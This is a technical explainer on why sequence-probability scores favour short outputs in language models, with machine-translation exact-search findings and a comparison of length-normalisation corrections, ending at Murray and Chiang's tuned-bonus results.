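# Length collapse under sequence-probability rewards, and how length normalisation counters it

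## How a language model scores a sequence, and how a score becomes a reward

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of any possible reply by multiplying the probability of the reply's first piece by the probability of the second piece given the first, and so on to the end. No factor exceeds 1, so longer replies tend to have lower probabilities. Ranking replies by this probability, or training a model to raise it, therefore tends to favour short replies.

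Length bias is a score's tendency to favour short or long outputs for reasons unrelated to quality. In training, a bias towards short outputs can compound, with each round of updates making them more common until the answers are too short to be useful. This is called length collapse, and a later section covers the runs in which it happened. The remedies, called length normalisation, rescale the score by some function of length, most simply by dividing it by the number of pieces.

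### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model scores text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Many models get their list from byte-pair encoding, a compression procedure that merges strings of characters that often occur together. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting boundaries reflect frequency in a corpus, not grammar. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while linguists' conventions give "do" and "n't". The same sentence can therefore have different token counts under two models, so any score that divides by the token count depends on the tokeniser as well as the text.

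The list of tokens includes an end-of-sequence token, which is not text. A model ends its output by generating this token, so the token's position fixes the output's length. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) uses the example "she went home", whose probability is a product of four factors, one for each word and one for stopping after "home".

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the output, with the end-of-sequence token as the last of them. The chain rule of probability then gives

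p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

This product is the sequence probability. Suppose a prompt asks where someone went, and the reply "Home." consists of three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end-of-sequence token. Let their probabilities be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 (invented numbers). Then:

- sequence probability: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36
- summed log-probability: −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105 = −1.022
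- average log-probability: −1.022 / 3 = −0.341

The exponential of the average, 0.711, is the geometric mean of the three token probabilities. (Its inverse, 1.41, is the perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text.)

Logarithms are used mostly to avoid numerical underflow. The product of a thousand token probabilities of 0.4 is about 10⁻³⁹⁸, which is too small for a standard floating-point number, whereas the sum of their logarithms is about −916. Taking logarithms never changes how replies rank, because a larger product always has a larger logarithm, but dividing by length can. Take a second reply, "She went home.", with five tokens at 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. Its sequence probability is 0.226, well below the 0.36 of "Home.", but its average log-probability is −0.297, higher than the −0.341 of "Home.", so dividing by length ranks the longer reply first.

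### Why longer outputs usually score lower, and when they don't

A prefix is an output cut off partway through. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all the complete outputs that begin with it. Every output that begins "She went" also begins "She", so extending a prefix can remove outputs from that total but never add any. Each extension therefore multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1.

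A neural model always gives each token a probability below 1, so every added token lowers the sequence's score. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this property to build an exact search for machine translation. Once a partial translation scores below a complete one, the search can discard it and every translation that begins with it. This method fails under length normalisation, because an extra token with a high probability can raise the score.

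The rule is strict for prefixes but only a tendency for complete outputs, because a complete output includes its end-of-sequence token, and stopping in an odd place is improbable. In the "Home." example, the model gave the full stop a probability of 0.8 after "Home", which leaves at most 0.2 for stopping there. Without the full stop, the output can therefore score at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, whereas "Home.", which is one token longer, scores 0.36.

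Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021) state the general condition in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*. If an output is cut off at some point and ended there with an end-of-sequence token, the full output is more probable than the truncated one only if the product of all its remaining token probabilities is greater than the probability of stopping at the cut. That product shrinks as the remainder gets longer, while the probability of stopping at the cut stays the same. If the model gives a premature stop a probability of one in a thousand, a remainder of 31 tokens with probability 0.8 each is already less probable than stopping.

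Real models often fail the condition. Kulikov and colleagues tested translation models at every possible cut in the correct translations. The truncated version scored higher than the full translation at 34% of the cuts for the best model (German to English) and 56% for the worst (Chinese to English). The ideal figure isn't zero, because some truncated sentences are still good sentences, but most break off in the middle.

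### Sampling an output versus searching for the best one

This does not mean that a language model usually writes short text. A model can generate output by sampling or by searching. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, given the tokens before it, until it draws the end-of-sequence token. Each output then appears with the probability the model assigns it, so if training has fitted the distribution well, output lengths match those of the training text. Searching looks for the single output with the highest sequence probability. An exhaustive search is rarely feasible, so practitioners mostly use beam search, which extends partial outputs and keeps only a handful of the best-scoring ones at each step.

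Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, compared sampling with beam search on translation between English and German, Sinhala and Nepali. The lengths of sampled translations overlapped a fair amount with those of human references. Beam search produced different lengths from the references in almost all cases, and its translations were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz argue that a short best-scoring output is not evidence that a model underestimates length on average.

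An output can be the most probable of all and still have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, as empty translations show. When Stahlberg and Byrne ran their exact search on 2,169 English sentences, the highest-scoring German translation was empty, containing only an end-of-sequence token, for 51.8% of them. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from their own models, and an empty translation appeared for only 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, depending on the language pair. Where it did appear, it came up about 1.2 times in the 1,000 samples. The two studies used different models and data, so the figures don't describe one system. The most probable output can be this rare because the longer alternatives are so numerous that together they hold nearly all the probability, as the next section explains in full.

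### Reinforcement learning on text

Training a model on a score is a form of search, even though it works by sampling. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the model, scores them, and updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. With enough repetition, the model's samples move towards the highest-scoring outputs.

The vocabulary comes from robotics and games. The policy is the language model, seen as a distribution over outputs. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the prompt as the observation and each token as an action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the whole output as a single action, which fits better here because the whole text gets one score. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is the score given to that output. The score can come from a check of the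 answer, a second model that imitates human judgements, or the probability of some piece of text.

Rewards have flaws, and a policy that maximises one without restraint will drift into them. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where π_θ is the current policy, π_ref is a reference model (typically the policy's own starting point) and β sets the strength. The divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of how much more log-probability the policy gives them than the reference does. Implementations often estimate it token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, from the difference log π_θ − log π_ref at each token.

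The strength of this penalty varies considerably. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO, set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. When the reference moves, the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts but sets no fixed limit on how far it can drift from its starting point.

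GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the method behind many of the experiments in later sections. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts and computes their rewards r₁, …, r_G. Each rollout then gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving away from the policy that produced the samples. (That sampling policy lags slightly behind the current one and is not the reference model, so there are three sets of probabilities in play.)

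The advantages depend only on reward differences within the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all the rollouts earn the same reward, the numerators are zero and the group provides no learning signal, however many of the answers were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small gaps count as much as large ones. Suppose a group of four contains "Home." twice and "She went home." twice, with the token probabilities from before. If the reward is the sequence probability, the short replies get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. If the reward is the average log-probability, the signs swap but the sizes are still exactly 1, although the gap between the two rewards is now only about 0.04.

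The *DeepSeekMath* version of the objective also averages over the tokens of each rollout. This average is part of the training loss and is separate from length normalisation of the reward, so a run can use either without the other. GRPO does not always shorten outputs. When DeepSeek-AI used it with 16 rollouts per question and a reward for correct answers in the right format, the average response grew steadily longer over the run.

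### Four uses of sequence probability

Four kinds of system use sequence probability, or a rescaled version of it, as their score. They differ in which text they score and which text can change length.

The oldest use of a sequence score is ranking finished outputs. A system generates several candidates, scores each one and keeps the best. Ranking changes neither the model nor the candidates, so length bias can affect only which candidate is chosen. Neubig describes dividing the score by the number of words as the common, though heuristic, correction in translation.

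An own-output reward depends on the probability the model gives to the text it has just generated. The scored text is also the text whose length can change, so the policy can raise its reward just by writing less. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several such rewards, including the raw product and the average log-probability. The paper describes the second as simply the logarithm of the first, which is wrong because its own formula for the second also divides by length. That division can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two replies above.

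Preference training compares a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and adjusts the model to favour the preferred one. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Training scores the two responses in the data set, whose lengths are fixed. The length of the model's own outputs can still change after training if the model has learned to favour longer or shorter responses as well as better ones.

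With a reference-answer reward, the model first generates a reasoning trace, the working that precedes a final answer, and then earns reward according to the probability it gives to a known correct answer placed after that trace. Somebody else wrote that answer and its length is fixed, so the model cannot gain by shortening it. The reasoning trace can be any length, and its own probability doesn't enter the score. In a closely related method called RLP, described by He and colleagues, the model reasons before predicting the next token of ordinary text and earns reward for how much the reasoning improved the prediction.

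## Why the most probable output is often too short

A model's single most probable output, called the mode, may be empty even if the model answers in about 50 tokens nearly every time. The probability of a 50-token answer is split among millions of different answers, so each one can be less probable than the one empty output.

### The counting argument

The entropy of a next-token distribution is the average of −log p over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0.69 nats if two tokens have probability 0.5 each, and 0.33 nats if they have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Because each token adds its log p to the sequence's log-probability, entropy is the expected drop in that total when the next token is sampled from the distribution.

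If the entropy averages h nats per token, a sampled output of n tokens should cost about nh in total, so its probability is near e^(−nh). Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of this for language models. The cost of each sampled token differs from the entropy at that step by an amount that averages zero, whatever came before, so over a long text the differences mostly cancel. Older theorems of this kind assumed that the tokens were nearly independent, which is false of language, and this one does not. (The average entropy can differ from one output to another, so a single h for a whole model is a simplification.)

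Outputs that each have a probability of about e^(−nh) together hold nearly all the probability, so there must be about e^(nh) of them.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) illustrates the point with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is billions of times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. These sequences all have the same length, and the most probable one is odd because it is so repetitive. When lengths can vary, an output can also have a high probability because it is short, since very few factors are multiplied together.

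### The break-even length

Let q be the probability that the model ends its output at once. A typical output of n tokens scores higher than the empty one only if e^(−nh) > q, which means

n < ln(1/q) / h.

If a typical output loses h = 0.3 nats of log-probability per token and the empty output has probability q = 1 in 100,000, then a typical 50-token output has a probability of e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million. The empty output is about 33 times more probable. The two are equally probable when the typical output has a length of −ln(q) / h = 11.5 / 0.3, or about 38 tokens.

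Making q far smaller is of limited help, because the break-even length grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. At h = 0.3, each tenfold reduction in q adds fewer than eight tokens.

| Probability of the empty output | Break-even at h = 0.2 | At h = 0.3 | At h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 58 tokens | 38 tokens | 14 tokens |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 115 tokens | 77 tokens | 29 tokens |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 230 tokens | 154 tokens | 58 tokens |

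For a typical 1,000-token answer to outscore the empty output at h = 0.3, q would have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁰.

These values of h are realistic. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the exponential of the entropy per token, which they call the branching factor. On science and mathematics questions it ranged from 1.23 to 1.35 across six models, which is 0.21 to 0.30 nats. On story writing, which leaves more freedom, a base model (one with no training beyond predicting text) had a branching factor of 4.05, or 1.4 nats, and later versions of the same model had factors as low as 2.17, or 0.77 nats. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens at each step, so the entropies of the full distributions would be higher. They also found that the branching factor usually falls as an output goes on. Later tokens then lower the log-probability by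 less than early ones, so long outputs are penalised somewhat less than a constant h implies.

The formula compares the empty output with a typical long output, but to be the mode, the empty output must also be more probable than the best long output. In the coin example, each toss lowers the log-probability of a typical sequence by an average of 0.33 nats, but that of the all-heads sequence by only 0.11. A fixed alternative with a probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore becomes more probable than the typical sequence after 35 tosses, but more probable than the all-heads sequence only after 109. The break-even length is the length at which an ordinary good answer starts to score below an empty one, and the empty output may become the mode only at greater lengths.

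### Exact search in machine translation

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search and found that the most probable translation was empty for about half of their English sentences. They compared exact search with beam search using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Beam search with a width of 10 (keeping ten partial translations at each step) scored 30.3, and its translations had the same total length as the references. Exact search scored 2.1, and its translations were 6% as long as the references.

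Beam search failed to find the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its respectable results depended on those failures. As the counting argument predicts, the problem was worst for long sentences. The empty translation scored highest for nearly all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Other networks had the same problem, with the empty translation scoring highest for 47.7% of sentences in an older recurrent model and 25.8% in a larger and better Transformer.

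Stahlberg and Byrne then required every translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence. This ruled out empty outputs, but many of the best-scoring translations were still too short, at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length, just above the limit.

Fixing the length exactly worked much better. The table covers only the 48.3% of test sentences used for these slower searches, so its scores are not comparable with the 30.3 above. The length ratio is the length of the translations divided by that of the references.

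| Search | Treatment of length | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | none | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | none | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact | same length as the beam's translation | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | same length as the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam, width 10 | score divided by length | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact | score divided by length | 36.4 | 1.03 |

Among translations of the right length, the most probable one was as good as the one beam search found, or slightly better. Sequence probability was therefore useful for comparing translations of equal length, but unreliable when lengths differed. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length recovered 9.2 of the 9.8 BLEU points that exact search had lost, but the resulting translations were 3% too long and slightly worse than those from plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that length normalisation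 steers the search towards roughly the right length without fixing the model.

### Why a wider beam makes matters worse

A wider beam finds more probable outputs, but in translation those outputs tend to be shorter. At the first step, the end-of-sequence token ranks far below the plausible opening words, so a narrow beam discards it, while a wide beam can keep it. The empty output's score is then fixed because the output is complete, while every unfinished candidate's score falls with each token. An output that ends early can therefore rise to the top of the list if it stays in the beam for the first few steps.

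The harm depends on the task. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same Transformer design for both. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction levelled off after a width of 10 and did not get worse. A faulty sentence has only a few reasonable corrections, and the grammar model gave its most probable output 40% of the probability on average, so an early ending with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would not outrank it.

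Short outputs account for only part of the drop in translation quality with wide beams. Kulikov and colleagues retrained their translation models with a penalty on premature endings. The penalty reduced the share of cut points at which a truncated translation scored higher than the full one, from 34% to 3% for the best model and from 56% to 17% for the worst. With a strong enough penalty, output length stayed roughly constant as the beam widened. BLEU still declined, though less than before.

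Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, describe a cause of failure unrelated to length. They ran beam search on reasoning problems with three 7-billion-parameter language models and ranked candidates by perplexity, which already averages over tokens. Widening the beam brought no benefit at any width they tried. They argue that perplexity is a noisy measure of whether reasoning is correct, so the top-scoring candidate among many is probably one it overrates. Quality can therefore fall as the beam widens even without length bias, and checking output lengths helps to tell the two causes apart.

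### Why stopping early is as probable as it is

The counting argument does not explain the value of q. If the training data contain no empty translations, training should push q towards zero, so it is not obvious why so much probability remains.

Some researchers blame local normalisation, meaning that the probabilities of the next token sum to 1 at each step separately. Kenton Murray and David Chiang argued in 2018 that this makes it hard for a model to account for how probable the later tokens will be, and they linked the difficulty to a known fault called label bias. Eikema and Aziz reply that label bias arises when a model must commit itself before it has seen all of its input, as in simultaneous interpreting. An ordinary translation model has the whole source sentence before it produces the first word. The grammar-correction results are also evidence against this explanation, because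 that model was locally normalised too and its modes were fine. Local normalisation may contribute to the problem, but it can't cause it alone.

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) tested two other possible causes. They trained models in both directions between English and German and between Chinese and Japanese, then translated 200 sentences per direction with a beam width of 512.

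Label smoothing, a common training technique, sets the target for the correct token slightly below 1 (0.9 in Shi and colleagues' models) and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary. It could favour empty outputs by making an immediate ending more probable or by making good translations less probable. Shi and colleagues found mostly the second effect. For German to English, smoothing lowered the log-probability of ending at once from −8.94 to −9.41, which on its own would have reduced the number of empty outputs. But it also lowered the average log-probability of the reference translations from −0.40 to −0.51 per token. At that average, the score of a 20-token reference fell from −8.0 to −10.2, dropping below that of the empty output. The length at which a reference and the empty output score the same fell from 22 tokens to 18. The share of empty translations rose from 43% to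 52.5%, so smoothing made the problem worse but didn't cause most of it.

The shared end-of-sequence token mattered more. A model uses the same token, with one learned vector, to end outputs of every length. Training has to make that token very probable at the right position and very improbable everywhere else, but the token keeps some probability at positions where no training sentence ended. In the German-to-English model, ending immediately had a log-probability of −9.41, compared with −17.67 for the least likely word in the vocabulary. Immediate endings never occurred in training, so they should have been about as improbable as the least likely words.

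Shi and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. If uncertainty about length causes the leak, more predictable lengths should reduce it, so they removed English–German training pairs whose target had an unusual length for its source. Keeping the most common 75% of target lengths cut the share of empty translations from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping the most common 50% cut it to 1%. They also gave each output length its own end-of-sequence token, so five-word and six-word sentences ended with different tokens. In the German-to-English model, the log-probability of ending immediately fell to −30.7, and only 2.5% of translations were empty.

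That second experiment directly tests the effect of making q far smaller. If the drop in log-probability per token stayed at 0.51, the break-even length rose from 18 tokens to 60. The translations grew from 26% of the reference length to 74%, and from 31% to 86% in the English-to-German model, but they were still too short. So the shared token explains most of the empty outputs but not all of the bias towards short ones.

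Even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine training data in which a small fraction ε of the examples have a bad output, drawn from a list of ten. The good outputs number N, all equally likely. Each good output then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10, so the bad ones score higher when

ε > 1 / (1 + N/10).

For a bad output to be the most probable one when a simple sentence has 20 good translations, a third of the data would have to be bad. For a scientific abstract that could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, the bad fraction ε needs only to exceed 8 × 10⁻³⁰. (At 0.3 nats per token, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ typical outputs of 231 tokens.) A model that had learned this distribution exactly would almost never produce a bad abstract, but its most probable abstract would be bad. Bad outputs can also be long. A model that copies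 its input once in a billion times has the same problem, and dividing by length won't solve it, because the copy is about as long as a proper translation.

### Is the model at fault, or the search for its mode?

Eikema and Aziz argue that researchers had been blaming the models for a fault in the method used to choose outputs. Translations sampled from the models had about the right length and matched the training data fairly well in vocabulary and word order. However, the models' distributions were very flat. On held-out sentences from the training data, 1,000 samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they covered between 0.2% and 9%. For 42% to 87% of the test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Eikema and Aziz consider the most probable output close to arbitrary when no output has more than a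 tiny share of the probability.

They propose using the whole set of samples instead, through minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a number of translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty output resembles none of them and scores badly, however probable it is. With 30 samples per sentence, this method averaged 28.8 across the test sets on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. It beat beam search on average for the languages with little training data, but did worse between English and German, scoring 34.4 against beam search's 37.1.

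The argument is convincing, but model error is still part of the cause. Shi and colleagues found a probability of about 8 in 100,000 for an ending that never occurred in the training data, which is clearly an error, and changing the end-of-sequence token removed most of it. Yoshida and colleagues found a similar error in a story-writing model, which gave empty endings a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000 after training on clean data. An error this small rarely shows up in samples, but a search for the most probable output exposes it, and training on sequence probability can too.

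### The most probable outputs of large language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to the base model LLaMA-7B and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of that model trained to follow instructions. They used 1,000 human-written instructions.

| Model | Share of prompts with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
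| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Instruction training made empty modes much rarer but did not eliminate them. Prompts with longer reference answers had empty modes more often, which fits the counting argument. The probability of an empty output stayed level or fell as the answers got longer, but the probability of the most likely non-empty output fell faster. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with a single answer, while the other two models' empty modes generally came from open-ended prompts.

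Some of the modes that weren't empty were also bad, and length can't explain all of these failures. LLaMA's modes often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a piece of it, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts.

With smaller models, Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output of any length was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The best four-token translation was "Four people died", at −9.22. The best 12-token translation was a full and accurate sentence at −9.60, and was more probable than the best translations with six, eight or ten tokens. These findings agree with Stahlberg and Byrne's fixed-length results, but may not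 hold for much longer texts. Eikema and Aziz cite a study of open-ended writing, also at a fixed length, in which human ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell.

More recent work uses the power distribution, which favours the mode without always selecting it. This distribution raises the probability of every output to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger α concentrates it more on the mode. Suppose a model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 100,000 and divides the rest equally among e¹⁵ outputs of 50 tokens. With α = 4, the empty output's probability rises to about 1 in 4. If there are instead e³⁰ outputs of 100 tokens, it rises to nearly 1.

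Results from real models look more encouraging. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du used an approximate method to sample from the power distributions of base models. These models solved reasoning problems about as accurately as models trained by reinforcement learning, and Karan and Du concluded that high probability and good reasoning go together. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that this method and its successors don't really reach the power distribution. In practice, they keep the most likely of a few candidate continuations. Talwar and colleagues reproduced most of the gains of one such successor with a simple rule that makes this selection at regular intervals. Such a rule mostly compares partial outputs with the same number of tokens, which leaves little room for length bias. When they trained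 models to match the power distribution much more closely, the improvement over ordinary low-temperature sampling was erratic across models and tasks.

Chat systems have largely abandoned beam search, as Aboulalaâ notes, so their users rarely see the mode. For the much larger models of 2026, the case that the mode is often too short rests more on arithmetic than on exact search. Further training lowers the entropy per token, which raises the break-even length, but reasoning models also write far more. The lowest branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured on the science and mathematics questions was 1.23, for models trained to reason at length. At that rate, a typical output of 5,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, and an immediate ending would score higher unless its probability were even lower.

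## Choosing a length correction for ranking outputs

A system that ranks finished outputs can reduce length bias by changing the scoring formula, without changing the model. Suppose that, for the same prompt, candidate A has 5 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and candidate B has 20 tokens with an average of −0.3. The summed log-probability is −2.5 for A and −6.0 for B, so A ranks higher by sum and B ranks higher by average. We can't tell from these numbers alone which output is better. B's sum is 3.5 nats lower, but B has 15 more tokens, and length corrections differ in how much they compensate for those extra tokens.

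In the table, S is the output's summed log-probability, n is its number of tokens, and S₀ is the same sum computed without the prompt.

| Correction | Score | B outranks A if |
|---|---|---|
| None | S | never |
| Division by length | S / n | always |
| Division by a power of length | S / nᵃ | a > 0.63 |
| Google's penalty | S / ((5 + n)/6)ᵃ | a > 0.96 |
| Fixed bonus per token | S + γn | γ > 0.23 |
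| Prior over length | S + log P(n) | a length of 20 is over 33 times as probable as a length of 5 |
| Division by bytes | S / bytes | B has over 2.4 times as many bytes as A |
| Subtraction of the prompt-free score | S − S₀ | B's S₀ is over 3.5 below A's |

### What each correction assumes

Dividing by length ranks outputs by how probable their tokens are on average. This method has no parameters to tune, which *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gives as the reason it became the most widely used correction in machine translation.

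*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a softer correction. Google's engineers first divided by n, then by nᵃ, and usually found the best a between 0.6 and 0.7 on a development set (held-out data used for tuning). A wins at a = 0.6 (−0.95 against −0.99), but B wins at a = 0.7 (−0.74 against −0.81). The final formula replaced n with (5 + n)/6. Adding 5 weakens the correction for short outputs, so at a = 1 going from 5 tokens to 20 multiplies the divisor by 2.5 instead of 4. With this formula, A wins at a = 0.6 (−1.84 against −2.55), and B wins narrowly at a = 1 (−1.44 against −1.50). The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) misprints 5 + n as 1 + n, which would make B win at any a above 0.70.

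Google's tuning results suggest that the length correction was partly making up for missing content. On English-to-French translation, raising a from 0 to 0.8 lifted BLEU from 30.3 to 31.2. A separate coverage penalty, which marks down translations that neglect part of the source sentence, reached 31.4 with no length correction. With a mild coverage penalty, setting a to 1 lowered BLEU to 30.3. The engineers settled on a = 0.2, far below the values that had worked when the length correction was used alone.

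The fixed bonus per token comes from older, non-neural translation systems. A typical output loses h nats per token, as the previous section explained, so with a bonus of γ its score is about n(γ − h). Short outputs keep their advantage if γ is below h, and the score rises with length without limit if γ is above h. Because h is much higher for story writing than for mathematics questions, a bonus tuned on one task can fail badly on another. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* reviews a safeguard that stops adding the bonus at an expected length, calculated from the source sentence's length. If that limit were 12 tokens, B would need a bonus above 0.5 to beat A.

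A prior over length adds the log-probability of the output's length to its score, estimated from the lengths of outputs for similar inputs. This works well against absurd lengths but has little effect among plausible ones. At 0.3 nats per token, ten extra tokens lower an output's log-probability by 3 nats, so the greater length would have to be 20 times as probable to compensate. The prior also counts length twice, because the model's probability for an output already includes the probability of ending at that length.

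Dividing by the number of characters or bytes removes the dependence on the tokeniser. If A and B both have four bytes per token, B has four times as many bytes as A and ranks higher. If B instead consists of rare names that the tokeniser splits into two-byte tokens, it has only twice as many bytes as A and ranks lower.

Subtracting the prompt-free score measures how much the prompt raised the output's probability, and requires a second run of the model. Suppose the prompt-free scores are −9 for A and −11 for B. The prompt then adds 6.5 nats to A and 5 to B, so A ranks first. If B's prompt-free score were −20, B would rank first with a gain of 14. Gains add up over tokens just as losses do, so this correction can favour long outputs if it doesn't also divide by length.

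### When an extra token raises the score

Let m be the average log-probability of an output with n tokens, and add one token with log-probability ℓ. The average changes by

(nm + ℓ)/(n + 1) − m = (ℓ − m)/(n + 1).

The added token therefore raises the average only if its log-probability exceeds the current average. Under this marginal-token rule, predictable text can improve an averaged score. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, inserting four tokens with a probability of 0.99 each into A raises its average from −0.50 to −0.28, which is higher than B's, although the sum falls slightly, from −2.50 to −2.54. The lower an output's average is, the easier it is to raise by padding. Any token with a probability above 0.61 raises A's average, but only tokens above 0.74 raise B's.

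The other corrections set different thresholds. With a fixed bonus, a token raises the score if its probability exceeds e^(−γ), regardless of the rest of the output. With division by nᵃ, its log-probability must exceed roughly a times the current average, so padding has to be more predictable to raise the score. Google's penalty is even stricter for short outputs. At a = 0.6, only tokens with a probability above about 0.86 would improve A. When the prompt-free score is subtracted, a token raises the score only if the prompt made it more probable, so a stock phrase that is equally likely anywhere adds nothing.

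Real text has many predictable tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, used Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to sort questions into topics by scoring each topic's name. With the raw product, the model chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With averaging, it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &".

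Whole responses show a similar effect. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) grouped the tokens of reasoning responses by position and found that average log-probability rose steadily from beginning to end. Longer responses had more of these high-probability late tokens, and so had higher averages. In ranking, a padded output can win only if it is already among the candidates, but a model trained on an averaged reward can learn to write the padding itself, as a later section describes.

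### Murray and Chiang's tuned bonus

Murray and Chiang (2018) argued in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* that label bias explains why beam search produces translations that are too short and why widening the beam makes translations worse. In their toy example, a system translates "un hélicoptère" word by word. After "a", it has to divide its probability among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird". After "an", "autogyro" is the only option and gets all the probability. "An autogyro" can then have the highest total probability even though "an" was the less probable first word.

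The end-of-sequence token is an extreme case, because nothing comes after it to lower the score. For one sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation scored −10.1 and started at position 622 in the beam. By the third step, the correct translation scored lower than the empty one.

Eikema and Aziz later disputed this diagnosis, as the previous section explained, but the remedy doesn't depend on it. Murray and Chiang add a bonus of γ per token and learn γ from data. Ideally, training would raise the corrected score of the reference translation relative to all other translations. The gradient of that objective with respect to γ is the expected output length minus the reference length. Calculating the expected length is expensive, so they use the length of the top-scoring translation instead. The update is

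γ ← γ + η × (reference length − output length),

where η is a step size. If the outputs are too short, the bonus goes up. Tuning used about 1,000 sentences and took between 7 minutes and 18 hours, depending on the model and the beam width. The same procedure pushes the exponent in Google's penalty towards infinity, so that correction needs another tuning method.

The table gives their results for Russian to English, with the ratio of output length to reference length in brackets.

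| Beam width | BLEU, no correction | BLEU, tuned bonus | BLEU, divided by length | Tuned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 (0.90) | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.2 (0.96) | 0.716 |
| 50 | 23.8 (0.86) | 26.6 (0.98) | 26.3 (0.96) | 0.643 |
| 150 | 22.5 (0.81) | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.3 (0.97) | 0.617 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 (0.31) | 25.7 (1.02) | 25.3 (1.02) | 0.562 |

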